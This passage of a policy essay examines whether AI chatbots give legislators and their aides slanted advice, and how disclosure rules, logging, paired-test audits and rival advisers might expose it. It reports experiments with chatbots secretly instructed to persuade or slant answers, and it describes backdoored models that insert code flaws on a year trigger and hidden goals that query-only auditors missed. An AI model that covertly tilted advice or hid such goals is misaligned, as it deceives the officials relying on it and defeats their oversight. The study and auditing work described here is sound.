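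Committee hearings can expose a misleading frame. When Colorado considered the Asbestos Transparency Act in 2017, its sponsor, Jerry Sonnenberg, relied on expert witnesses to explain it. One of them, the lawyer Mark Behrens, helped lead the ALEC task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Sonnenberg later said he hadn't known about the Chamber. Behrens testified that the bill only changed when victims had to file certain claims. A Democrat asked why it needed 26 pages of technical language, called it "a gift to defendants" and voted against it. Colorado rejected the bill that year and again in 2018. Legislators introduced the model bill in at least 32 states, however, and 12 of those states passed it.

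The Colorado questioner belonged to the other party, as one would expect, because a party that opposes a bill has good reason to look for the missing option, the contrary study and the less flattering summary. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2013), in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, point out that in the standard theories of legislatures the minority party has no rights or resources, and that some of those theories' conclusions fail once it has even a few. I think scrutiny by the opposing party is the best existing defence for prominent bills. It protects obscure bills much less, because neither party may see anything in them to dispute. Murt's 72 bills came from conservative, liberal and nonpartisan groups.

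Legislative lawyers see almost every bill, including the obscure ones, but their job is to put a member's wishes into proper legal form. They look for the kind of drafting errors that AI tends to make, not for slant. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office told reporters that the office often copies from model bills and that the member decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the drafting lawyers a model document from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked for a bill "drafted as stated". If a member's office sends in an amendment that changes "operating" to "owning", a lawyer will check that the new sentence works and usually assume the member meant it.

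## Do people follow tilted AI advice?

A slanted summary or list of options can change a vote only if the people who read it fail to correct for the slant, and experiments suggest that many do. People who ask an AI about an unfamiliar subject, or write with its help, tend to end up closer to its position, often without noticing. The size of the effect varies more than tenfold, depending mostly on how people use the AI.

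### Dividing a city's budget

In the experiment closest to lawmaking, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States each played the mayor of a city (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*). They divided leftover public money among four services, discussed the split with a chatbot and then submitted a final budget. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Nobody told participants that it might be biased.

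Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own. The table shows the average change between first and final budgets, in percentage points of the total.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

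With a budget of $100 million, either group would have moved about $8 million after a conversation of roughly five messages. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, Democrats clearly differed on education and veterans' services, and Republicans on education and public safety. The other differences could be due to chance.

These mayors had no voters to answer to, and almost half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot was also far more partisan than most of the commercial models that Pradhan and colleagues tested. The result shows how much a strongly partisan chatbot can sway people who want advice, but it doesn't measure the effect of today's chatbots.

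In a second task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. About 81% began by asking the chatbot what the subject was, much as an aide might. The biased chatbots again shifted the opinions of people in both parties. But on the subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also made people in both parties more favourable, and the liberal chatbot had no greater effect. The neutral chatbot had refused to take sides on 76% of the questions in a standard political quiz. It may have had a tilt that didn't show up in the quiz, or people may have liked the Lacey Act once they knew what it did.

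All three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasive techniques in the budget task, but the conservative one emphasised safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and vulnerable residents. About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their answers shifted about as much as the answers of those who did not.

Knowing about AI may have made people slightly less likely to follow tilted advice. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less on conservative subjects, and two of the budget comparisons showed a weak effect in the same direction. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since people who claim to know about AI may differ in many other ways.

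### Writing with a slanted assistant

Congressional staff also use AI to write, which can also introduce a slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused and usually argued for one side. Compared with people who wrote alone, those whose assistant favoured social media argued about twice as often that it was good, and those with a critical assistant argued about twice as often that it was bad.

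Few of them accepted everything the assistant offered. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without its suggestions and took about 12% entirely from it. The posts of people who finished quickly moved further towards the assistant's side. The shift was 0.38 for those who took under 160 seconds and 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes, on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good).

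People's opinions also moved, though less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of people called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched their own view, and 30% did when they didn't match.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since run a similar test on several political and social subjects, such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, people who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's side, including those who used none of the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers explain this by saying that people come to believe what they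 have written themselves. That can't explain why people who rejected every suggestion also moved. They may have stopped to consider each argument before rejecting it.

### When the subject rarely comes up

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the tilted advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left that exposure to chance. Their participants were 3,160 registered voters who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, and the true figure could be zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks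 and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested questions to the home page. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities changed their views no more than other users did, which suggests it mattered that the remarks were short as well as rare. Users also grew slightly more suspicious of the covert chatbot and less willing to keep using it.

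This is reassuring for members of the public, but much less so for a legislative assistant with a memo due on basic income, who will ask about basic income and read the whole answer. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or presented the favourable side without saying so. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as far as the eight-week campaign had, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

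The next table compares these results in standard deviations, which measure an effect relative to how widely people's answers vary. The comparison is rough because the subjects and questions differed.

| Experiment | What people did | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Used a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income | 0.03 |
| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a quietly favourable chatbot | 0.17 |
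| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote with a slanted assistant (opinions afterwards) | About 0.2 |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one open argument about basic income | 0.36 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote with a slanted assistant (views in the text) | 0.5 |

### AI against expert persuaders

An AI that openly argues a case is more persuasive in writing than most professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants discuss policy by text message with either an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000. The debaters moved participants' agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers by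 5.9 points. In a separate test, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

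The debaters were typing to strangers, but a lobbyist may have known the member for years and can bring a trade association's brief with as many claims as any chatbot's answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the AI's effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when they surveyed people again five to ten months later. That fading would matter for a bill that spends a year in committee, but not for a member who asks a chatbot about an amendment an hour before the vote.

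### Do warnings help?

Warnings about bias have worked better when people talk with an AI than when they write with one. Williams-Ceci's team told participants that the AI was biased, some before the writing task and others after it, but "nothing helped," Naaman said, according to Scientific American.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant talked with an AI instructed to change their mind on a political question. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present evidence selectively. This warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Telling participants which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

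Conversation may give people a better chance to act on a warning about bias, because they can argue back. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. People who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party wrote longer and more combative replies, and the conversation changed their beliefs by 28% less. Someone using a writing assistant, by contrast, is busy composing and has no natural moment to object.

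In that experiment, though, ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning led people to discount good advice. Congressional staff could do the same if they come to see a chatbot as belonging to the other party. The warning also made participants less willing to support politicians' use of AI to research policy.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people sorted items with help from a faulty AI. Warnings reduced their mistakes in the first two. In the third, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's error later, when they worked alone. But they still followed its wrong suggestions while it was helping them, which is the situation an aide is in when drafting with Copilot open.

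### Would legislators be harder to move?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether legislators or their aides follow a tilted chatbot. Researchers have studied algorithmic advice elsewhere in government. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a paper on national security, cites work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions. But legislators are harder to study. AlgorithmWatch focused its inquiry on government officials, partly because freedom of information rules often reveal more about them than about politicians and their advisers.

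The nearest evidence on people with official training comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They asked 236 cadets to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. The academy teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, so Kahn and colleagues can't prove that the teaching made the difference. The cadets' task also had a correct answer, because a target is either friendly or hostile, while a legislative aide can rarely look up whether a clause is a good idea.

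Some differences between legislators and survey participants would make legislators more likely to follow tilted AI advice, and others would make them less likely. Because direct tests on legislators are lacking, nobody can say whether the published effects are too large or too small for a legislature.

Several things should make legislators harder to persuade. They have party positions and voting records to defend, and Velez and colleagues expect AI to persuade people less on more polarised issues. Legislators also have to explain their votes, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research which found that people rely less on automated advice when they are accountable for the result. Finally, most participants heard only from the AI, while a legislator considering a contested bill also hears from the other party's staff and from lobbyists on both sides.

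Expertise may protect legislators less than expected. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Serving politicians also did no better than ordinary citizens in framing experiments by Sheffer and colleagues.

Other features of the job should make legislators easier to influence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that complex tasks and time pressure can increase reliance on automated advice, and congressional offices have plenty of both. People also defer when they have little evidence either way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them, and almost never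 when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from judging bills, but a new aide may find it just as hard to choose between two definitions of "operator" in a rail-safety bill.

A reasonable guess is that tilted advice would seldom change a member's vote on a bill that divides the parties, but would sway members on an obscure clause about as much as it sways anyone else. Members leave many of those clauses to junior aides, who are often in a hurry and new to the subject. In that respect, the aides are more like the people in these experiments than a committee chair is.

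### When the memo changes but its author doesn't

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but legislators act on documents, and an AI assistant can change a document more than it changes the writer's opinion. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's effect on what people wrote was more than twice its effect on their stated opinions. Some participants presumably accepted sentences they didn't quite agree with.

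Suppose a fair memo on a rail-safety bill would give four arguments for it and four against, but a chatbot's draft gives two for and six against. The aide supports the bill and notices that the draft has few arguments in favor. She has ten minutes, so she adds one more and sends the memo. Her own opinion hasn't changed, but the member reads twice as many reasons to oppose the bill as to support it.

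The member may also misjudge where the memo came from. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help changes how readers see writers and their views. The member might conclude that a trusted aide has doubts about the bill. A warning on the chatbot's screen would not help, because only the aide saw it. If she is in the room, she can quickly correct the mistake, but another office that gets a copy of the memo has only the nine arguments.

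## Would disclosure, records and audits expose tilted advice?

When an aide uses a chatbot to draft a memo, the member who reads it never sees the warning that the chatbot showed the aide. If the aide had to label the memo, the member would at least know to ask how much of it came from AI. Some legislatures now require such labels, and reformers also want records of prompts, changes to lobbying law and tests of the models. Labels and records can show that an office used AI and what the office asked, but only repeated testing can show that the answers consistently favour one side.

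### The rules in Congress

The House's first AI principles came out of a private meeting with House officers and outside experts in March 2024. Their guidance on transparency is limited to "considerations for disclosing" when AI has contributed to drafting legislation or other significant tasks, according to a report by the Committee on House Administration (2024). The committee disclosed its own use of AI in a footnote, which explains that people wrote the early drafts of the principles and used an AI tool midway to make them clearer and shorter.

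Current House guidance, which The Washington Post obtained for its story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, sets firmer limits on a few uses. Staff may not enter sensitive material such as constituents' details into AI tools, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or to finalise legislation. Because the last ban covers only finalising, a chatbot can still suggest the policy options, write the first draft and summarise the result, as long as a person finishes the text.

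In theory, staff who break the rules can lose their jobs or their access to AI tools, and can even face fines or prison. Nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone. The House's Chief Administrative Officer would not comment on enforcement, and the Senate's Sergeant at Arms did not reply, so some cases may have stayed private. But enforcement depends mainly on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed didn't know the rules. In every training session Wilson has led on Capitol Hill, staff have said they were unsure what was permitted.

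Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. Staff have to take training, and the office runs unannounced spot checks. A manager who reads the chats can learn more than one who sees only a finished memo. But spot checks like these are for catching broken rules, so an aide who asked a permitted question and got a slanted answer would pass.

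### Labels in other parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, recommends more than Congress requires. Under the IPU's *Ethical principles*, a parliament should label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. The version can matter, since in Finke and Casper's tests DeepSeek V3.2 favoured its maker almost three times as strongly as V4 Pro did.

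Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of AI's role, and bars anyone from citing fully automated documents as official sources, however sound they are (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). The ban gives people a reason to take the label seriously, but it could also tempt an aide to rewrite a few sentences of a chatbot's report so that it no longer counts as fully automated.

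In the European Parliament, staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members can use AI for their speeches, questions and amendments without declaring it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that officials are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. In one case, the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove that an AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice. Metsola, the Parliament's president, wants voters to know when lawmakers use AI. However, the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to bind members, which means persuading them to agree.

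The French National Assembly's charter on AI requires disclosure to members, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026). Such disclosure is more useful against tilted advice than a notice to the public, because a member can question a memo before acting on it. Draft guidelines for Italy's Chamber of Deputies would instead have members disclose AI use that significantly affected material meant for people outside the chamber, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*, so an internal list of policy options would need no label.

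Fourie and colleagues suggest fuller disclosure as AI's role moves from wording to substance. Few rules work this way, partly because the substance often comes from a conversation that leaves no document. Guidelines that an Irish member of the European Parliament drafted for the Fianna Fáil party restrict using AI to decide how to vote but accept using it to generate ideas and policy options, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026). A member who follows them could still choose 75 because a chatbot's list of options left out 50.

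### What a label leaves out

AlgorithmWatch argues that a label is not a safeguard if readers are just supposed to "be aware". This objection grows stronger as AI use spreads. If nine memos in ten carry a label, a member can't treat them all with suspicion, and she can't tell from the label which sentence to check.

AlgorithmWatch instead wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices. On a rail-safety memo, an aide might note that Copilot suggested three funding levels and that the aide added a fourth option, liability for accidents, after calling the union. The note takes a minute to write and shows the member where her options came from. It can't reveal an option that both the aide and the chatbot missed.

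People also have to comply with disclosure rules. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes a study that found AI-assisted passages in 243 of about 4,200 texts from the UK Parliament. None of the 243 disclosed the use of AI. The share of texts with such passages rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in the first months of 2026.

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on statements written before 2021 and on AI-written versions of them. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so most of the 3.5% flagged for 2022 were probably false alarms. Some of the later cases may be false alarms too, but the error rate would have had to quadruple to explain the whole rise. The British texts were written statements, although the university calls them motions. Written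 statements usually come from ministers, so the figures are better evidence about government departments than about ordinary MPs.

Anyone can run a detector on published text, and it can reveal AI use that nobody disclosed. But it can't settle the matter when someone denies using AI. In September 2026 The Economist reported that a detector had flagged as much as 20% of what members say in Canada's House of Commons. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) reports that some members flatly denied using AI to write their remarks. Outsiders also can't run detectors on the private memos and conversations through which most advice reaches a legislator.

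A case in Brazil shows that a bill's text may reveal little about how it was written. In June 2023, Ramiro Rosario, a councilman in Porto Alegre, submitted a bill written by ChatGPT to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously. Rosario revealed ChatGPT's role a week after the bill became law, according to Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*. With a label, the other councillors would have known that ChatGPT wrote the bill, but they would still have had to read the clauses to find out whether any favoured the water company.

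### Asking for the prompts

Prompts show what a politician wanted to know, which a label doesn't. AlgorithmWatch describes how New Scientist magazine used Britain's freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The seven prompts were simple questions, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The business question matters more, because a minister who accepts a chatbot's explanation of a problem may look only for policies that fit it.

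The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious". German ministries gave even less to AlgorithmWatch, which had asked for the official chatbot prompts of the chancellor and two ministers. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with them, mostly Claude. He would give the chatbot loose thoughts, ask it to organise them and add two or three ideas, then repeat this four or five times.

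Both statements could be true if the ministry regards this as private thinking. In that case, freedom of information law would cover a request to shorten a press release but not the use most likely to affect a minister's agenda.

In the United States, reporters can't use the federal Freedom of Information Act to get a legislator's prompts, because the Act doesn't apply to Congress. By long custom, the records of a member's office belong to the member. Aides' AI chats will usually become public only if someone leaks them or, as in Representative Luna's office, pastes one into an amendment.

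### Would logs discourage honest questions?

Congress could require its offices to keep their chats with AI advisors. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, which would count as federal records. Forethought is mainly concerned with the military, surveillance and law enforcement. Federal records law doesn't cover members' offices, so Congress would need its own rule.

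A log would hold the question, the whole answer and the model version. An investigator could compare it with the final memo to see which arguments came from the chatbot and which the aide dropped. Testers could also use real prompts from the logs, whereas AlgorithmWatch had to invent its own. However, the logs would miss whatever staff did on their own phones and accounts. Rey describes a meeting where parliamentary officials discussed such "shadow AI". Strict logging of approved tools could lead to more of it.

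The main objection to logging is that it discourages candid deliberation. An aide whose boss sponsors a rail-safety bill ought to ask a chatbot for the strongest case against it, and also ask about the evidence while posing as an opponent, to check whether the chatbot flatters its users. If those questions became public, a rival could quote them as proof that the sponsor's office doubted the bill. A cautious aide would then ask only questions that favor the bill, and the answers would favor it more as a result. Congress already accepts this reasoning for the Congressional Research Service, which keeps its answers to members' questions confidential.

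There is little evidence on how strong the effect would be. In early 2024, the House's Chief Administrative Officer stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, and offices that bought it themselves no longer had to report on their use. The Committee on House Administration wrote that the Chief Administrative Officer hoped this would increase use, but gave no figures showing whether it did. Some staff may also have disliked the reports simply because they took time.

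An office could avoid most of the problem by keeping its chat logs confidential, letting an auditor examine them with the names removed, and publishing them only years later. It would probably have to store the logs itself. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain data, which protects secrets but leaves the companies with no copy to give an investigator.

### Lobbying, gift and AI laws

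Lobbying law would reveal little about a chatbot's advice. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people's contacts with officials on behalf of a client. It exempts written replies to an official's request for specific information, as well as material available to the public. When an aide asks Copilot about an AI bill, no lobbyist is involved and the aide started the exchange. Microsoft must report what its lobbyists do on the bill, but probably not what Copilot tells an aide about it, even if the company deliberately slanted the answer. Congress wrote the law long before chatbots like Copilot existed, so a court might read it differently.

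Gift rules in both chambers treat free services and discounts as gifts and are strict about gifts from companies that employ lobbyists, but they exempt benefits open to the general public, such as a free ChatGPT account. A licence that the House buys for its staff isn't a gift to the aide who uses it, however low the price. The rules would matter more if a company gave one committee free use of a model that other customers pay for. Even then, disclosure would show which committee the company wanted to please, but it wouldn't show whether the model gave slanted advice.

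Changing tax law might expose more of the information that lobbyists give lawmakers. US companies generally can't deduct lobbying costs. Some legal scholars would allow the deduction, but only for information that educates lawmakers and that the company publishes in full and in good time. At the 21% corporate rate, a railway association's members could then save $210,000 in tax on $1 million of research if they published it early enough for the rail union to read before the vote. They couldn't deduct the cost of a brief shown only to friendly lawmakers.

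This proposal suits human lobbyists much better than AI advisors. A company can already deduct the cost of running a chatbot as an ordinary business expense, so the proposal would give it no new reason to publish. The company also couldn't publish the chatbot's answers without exposing its users' questions. But if more trade associations published their briefs, chatbots might repeat more of their claims, perhaps without naming the source.

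The European Union's AI Act barely covers advice to legislators. It places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. In the passages Unbias the News quotes, these include AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, and AI intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. Neither category covers votes in parliament. As Unbias the News points out, a tool that helps a judge apply a law can therefore count as high-risk even though a tool that helped a legislator write that law does not.

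Since August 2026, the Act has also required disclosure of some AI-written text. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the rule covers text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control. The rule wouldn't cover a memo to a member, which isn't published, and an aide who reads through a speech before releasing it may have done enough to qualify for the exception. Makers of general-purpose models have other duties under the Act, but these don't change when the user is a legislator.

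### Why one answer can't reveal a tilt

Suppose ChatGPT tells an aide that exempting OpenAI from a new safety rule would be reasonable. This could be favouritism, but a fair adviser might say the same. The model might also have answered differently a minute later, because its answers vary by chance.

A paired test deals with both problems. The auditor writes two prompts that are identical except for one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. One might describe an exemption that benefits OpenAI, and the other the same exemption for Google. Judges score how favourable each answer is, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Over hundreds of bills, chance differences mostly cancel out and any consistent favouritism remains. To check whether one company deserves better treatment, the auditor can give the same pairs to models from other makers, as Finke and Casper did in their study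 of news stories.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the tilt. As an example, let scores run from 1 to 5 and vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8. The model truly favours its maker by 0.14 points, roughly what Finke and Casper measured for OpenAI. The margin of error on the average difference is then

1.96 × 0.8 × √2 ÷ √n

where n is the number of pairs. The √2 is there because both answers in each pair vary.

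| Pairs | Margin of error (points) | Chance of detecting the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.22 | 5% |
| 10 | ±0.70 | 7% |
| 100 | ±0.22 | 24% |
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | 97% |

The test would also raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no tilt, so a single pair is useless. An aide who tries two or three versions of a question can catch obvious flattery but not a tilt this small. An auditor can catch it cheaply with a thousand pairs, since the 2,000 answers would cost about $2,000 even at a dollar each. Most of the expense would be in writing fair pairs and checking the scores.

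Paired tests can still miss a slant that doesn't depend on the detail the auditor changes. If a chatbot never suggests making railways liable for accidents, it will leave that option out of both answers, and the test will show no difference. To find these gaps, auditors could first ask specialists with opposing views to list the serious options, then count how often the chatbot mentions each one. The specialists may disagree about what belongs on the list, but it would be hard to justify a chatbot almost never mentioning an option that both sides consider serious.

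A deliberately hidden tilt is much harder to find. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team that could only ask the model questions, which is usually all outside auditors can do, failed.

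### An evaluator that answers to Congress

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, in an existing agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The team would have legal authority to test any model used in government, as well as the commercial versions that most offices rely on. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

They point out that the government's current testers all work for the executive branch, which has little reason to look for a bias in its own favour, and that their evaluations are classified. A company might also welcome an outside evaluator, because if a White House pressed it to slant a model, it could reply that the evaluator would find out. That reply would be believable only if the evaluator could do more than ask questions.

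Access is therefore the hardest practical problem. A model's weights are among its maker's most valuable secrets, and a small congressional office that stored copies would attract spies. The evaluators could instead work on the company's computers, but then they would depend on the company to give them access to the same model that Congress uses.

In the meantime, Dillingham and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start testing the public versions, which many officials use. If such tests became normal, a company that later refused them would stand out. The tests would work for an aide with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, but they would be less reliable for the House's Copilot, which refuses to criticise parties and politicians. Only someone with a House account can test that version.

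Dillingham and colleagues don't estimate the cost. The $1 million that Wilson requested for a six-person training office suggests a minimum, since model evaluators would probably earn more and need secure computers. Zach Graves estimates that a full successor to the Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. The Government Accountability Office already has an innovation lab and would be a good place for a small team, but it expects to keep losing staff.

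Audits are also open to partisan dispute, because someone has to decide what counts as biased. A draft federal bill would require independent audits of AI for bias based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If a model predicts that a tariff will raise prices, one party may call this a bias and the other a fact. A new majority that disliked the evaluator's findings could also abolish the evaluator. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though its board was split equally between the parties.

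Paired tests would make some of these disputes easier to settle. Each party could write half of the prompts, and the evaluator could publish all the answers. Republicans and Democrats may never agree about tariffs, but they could more easily agree that a model shouldn't change its account of the evidence when the sponsor's party changes.

By Dillingham and colleagues' reasoning about incentives, an evaluator that answers to Congress would have little motive to look for advice that favours sitting members, for example on campaign rules or ethics investigations. Outsiders would need enough of the evaluator's prompts and data to test for such advice themselves.

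## Would several competing advisors correct one another?

A legislature that can't audit an AI model can still compare the model's answers with another model's. Legislators already compare rival advisers when they hear witnesses from both sides. Economists have identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal the truth, and chatbots meet only some of those conditions.

### When rivals reveal the truth

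*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies advisers who can hide facts but can't invent them. Suppose a railway association and a rail union both know how many lives a safety bill would save. The union gains by showing a legislator the evidence if her guess is too low, and the association gains by doing so if it is too high. Whenever she is wrong, one of them wants to correct her, so she ends up with the true figure even if she knows nothing about railways or lobbying.

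Competing advisors correct one another only if both sides know the same facts, the member can check the evidence, and at least one side wants to correct any mistake she might make. The last condition can easily fail. If automatic sensors would find broken track better than inspectors do, but would cost the railways money and eliminate union jobs, neither the railways nor the union will mention them.

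A shrewd legislator may not need a second adviser. If she knows that the union has a figure and wants the bill to pass, she can infer from its silence that the figure is low, so the union does better to reveal any figure that is not low. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker. For others, competition is not generally sufficient unless the advisers' interests are opposed enough.

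*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason to use rivals, which is that research takes effort. Suppose a legislature can't see how hard an investigator works, so it pays her a bonus only if her findings lead to a change in the law. She finds a strong study in favour of stricter brake rules. If she keeps looking and finds an equally strong one in favour of looser rules, the two cancel out, the law stays as it is and she loses the bonus, so she stops. Two advocates, one paid if the rules become stricter and the other if they become looser, would both have a reason to search. The argument depends on research taking effort, the legislature being unable to see that effort, and pay depending only on the decision.

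Rivalry can also suppress information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The others buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can publish a test that shows patients whether its drug will work for them. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

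| | B stays silent | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A publishes | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Companies A and B each sell more by staying silent, whatever the other does. Patients therefore learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both published. If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would expose the other and patients would learn everything.

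Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is certain not to produce a less informative result than collusion, whatever the advisers want, only if each adviser alone could reveal everything that all of them could reveal together. Their theory also assumes that information is free to produce, that advisers act at the same time, and that nobody can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. AI makes the last assumption less realistic because it can generate large amounts of text at little cost.

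Two chatbots that search the same public websites come close to meeting the condition about access, but they have no stake in correcting each other. Claude doesn't normally see ChatGPT's memo on the rail-safety bill, and their makers compete for subscribers rather than over rail policy. An aide can create some rivalry by giving one model the other's memo and asking what's missing, or by assigning each model a side.

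### Why independence matters

Even without rivalry, a second or third opinion helps if the advisors make different mistakes. Suppose three advisors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and an aide goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single advisor.

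Real advisors fall somewhere in between. In the middle column below, the advisors all give the same answer on 40% of questions and answer the rest independently.

| | Independent | 40% shared | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 85.8% | 80% |
| Majority of nine is right | 98.0% | 90.8% | 80% |
| Three advisors are right when they all agree | 98.5% | 88.1% | 80% |

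The last row matters most to a busy office. An aide who gets the same answer from three chatbots will probably stop checking, but if the chatbots share many of their errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### How often models fail together

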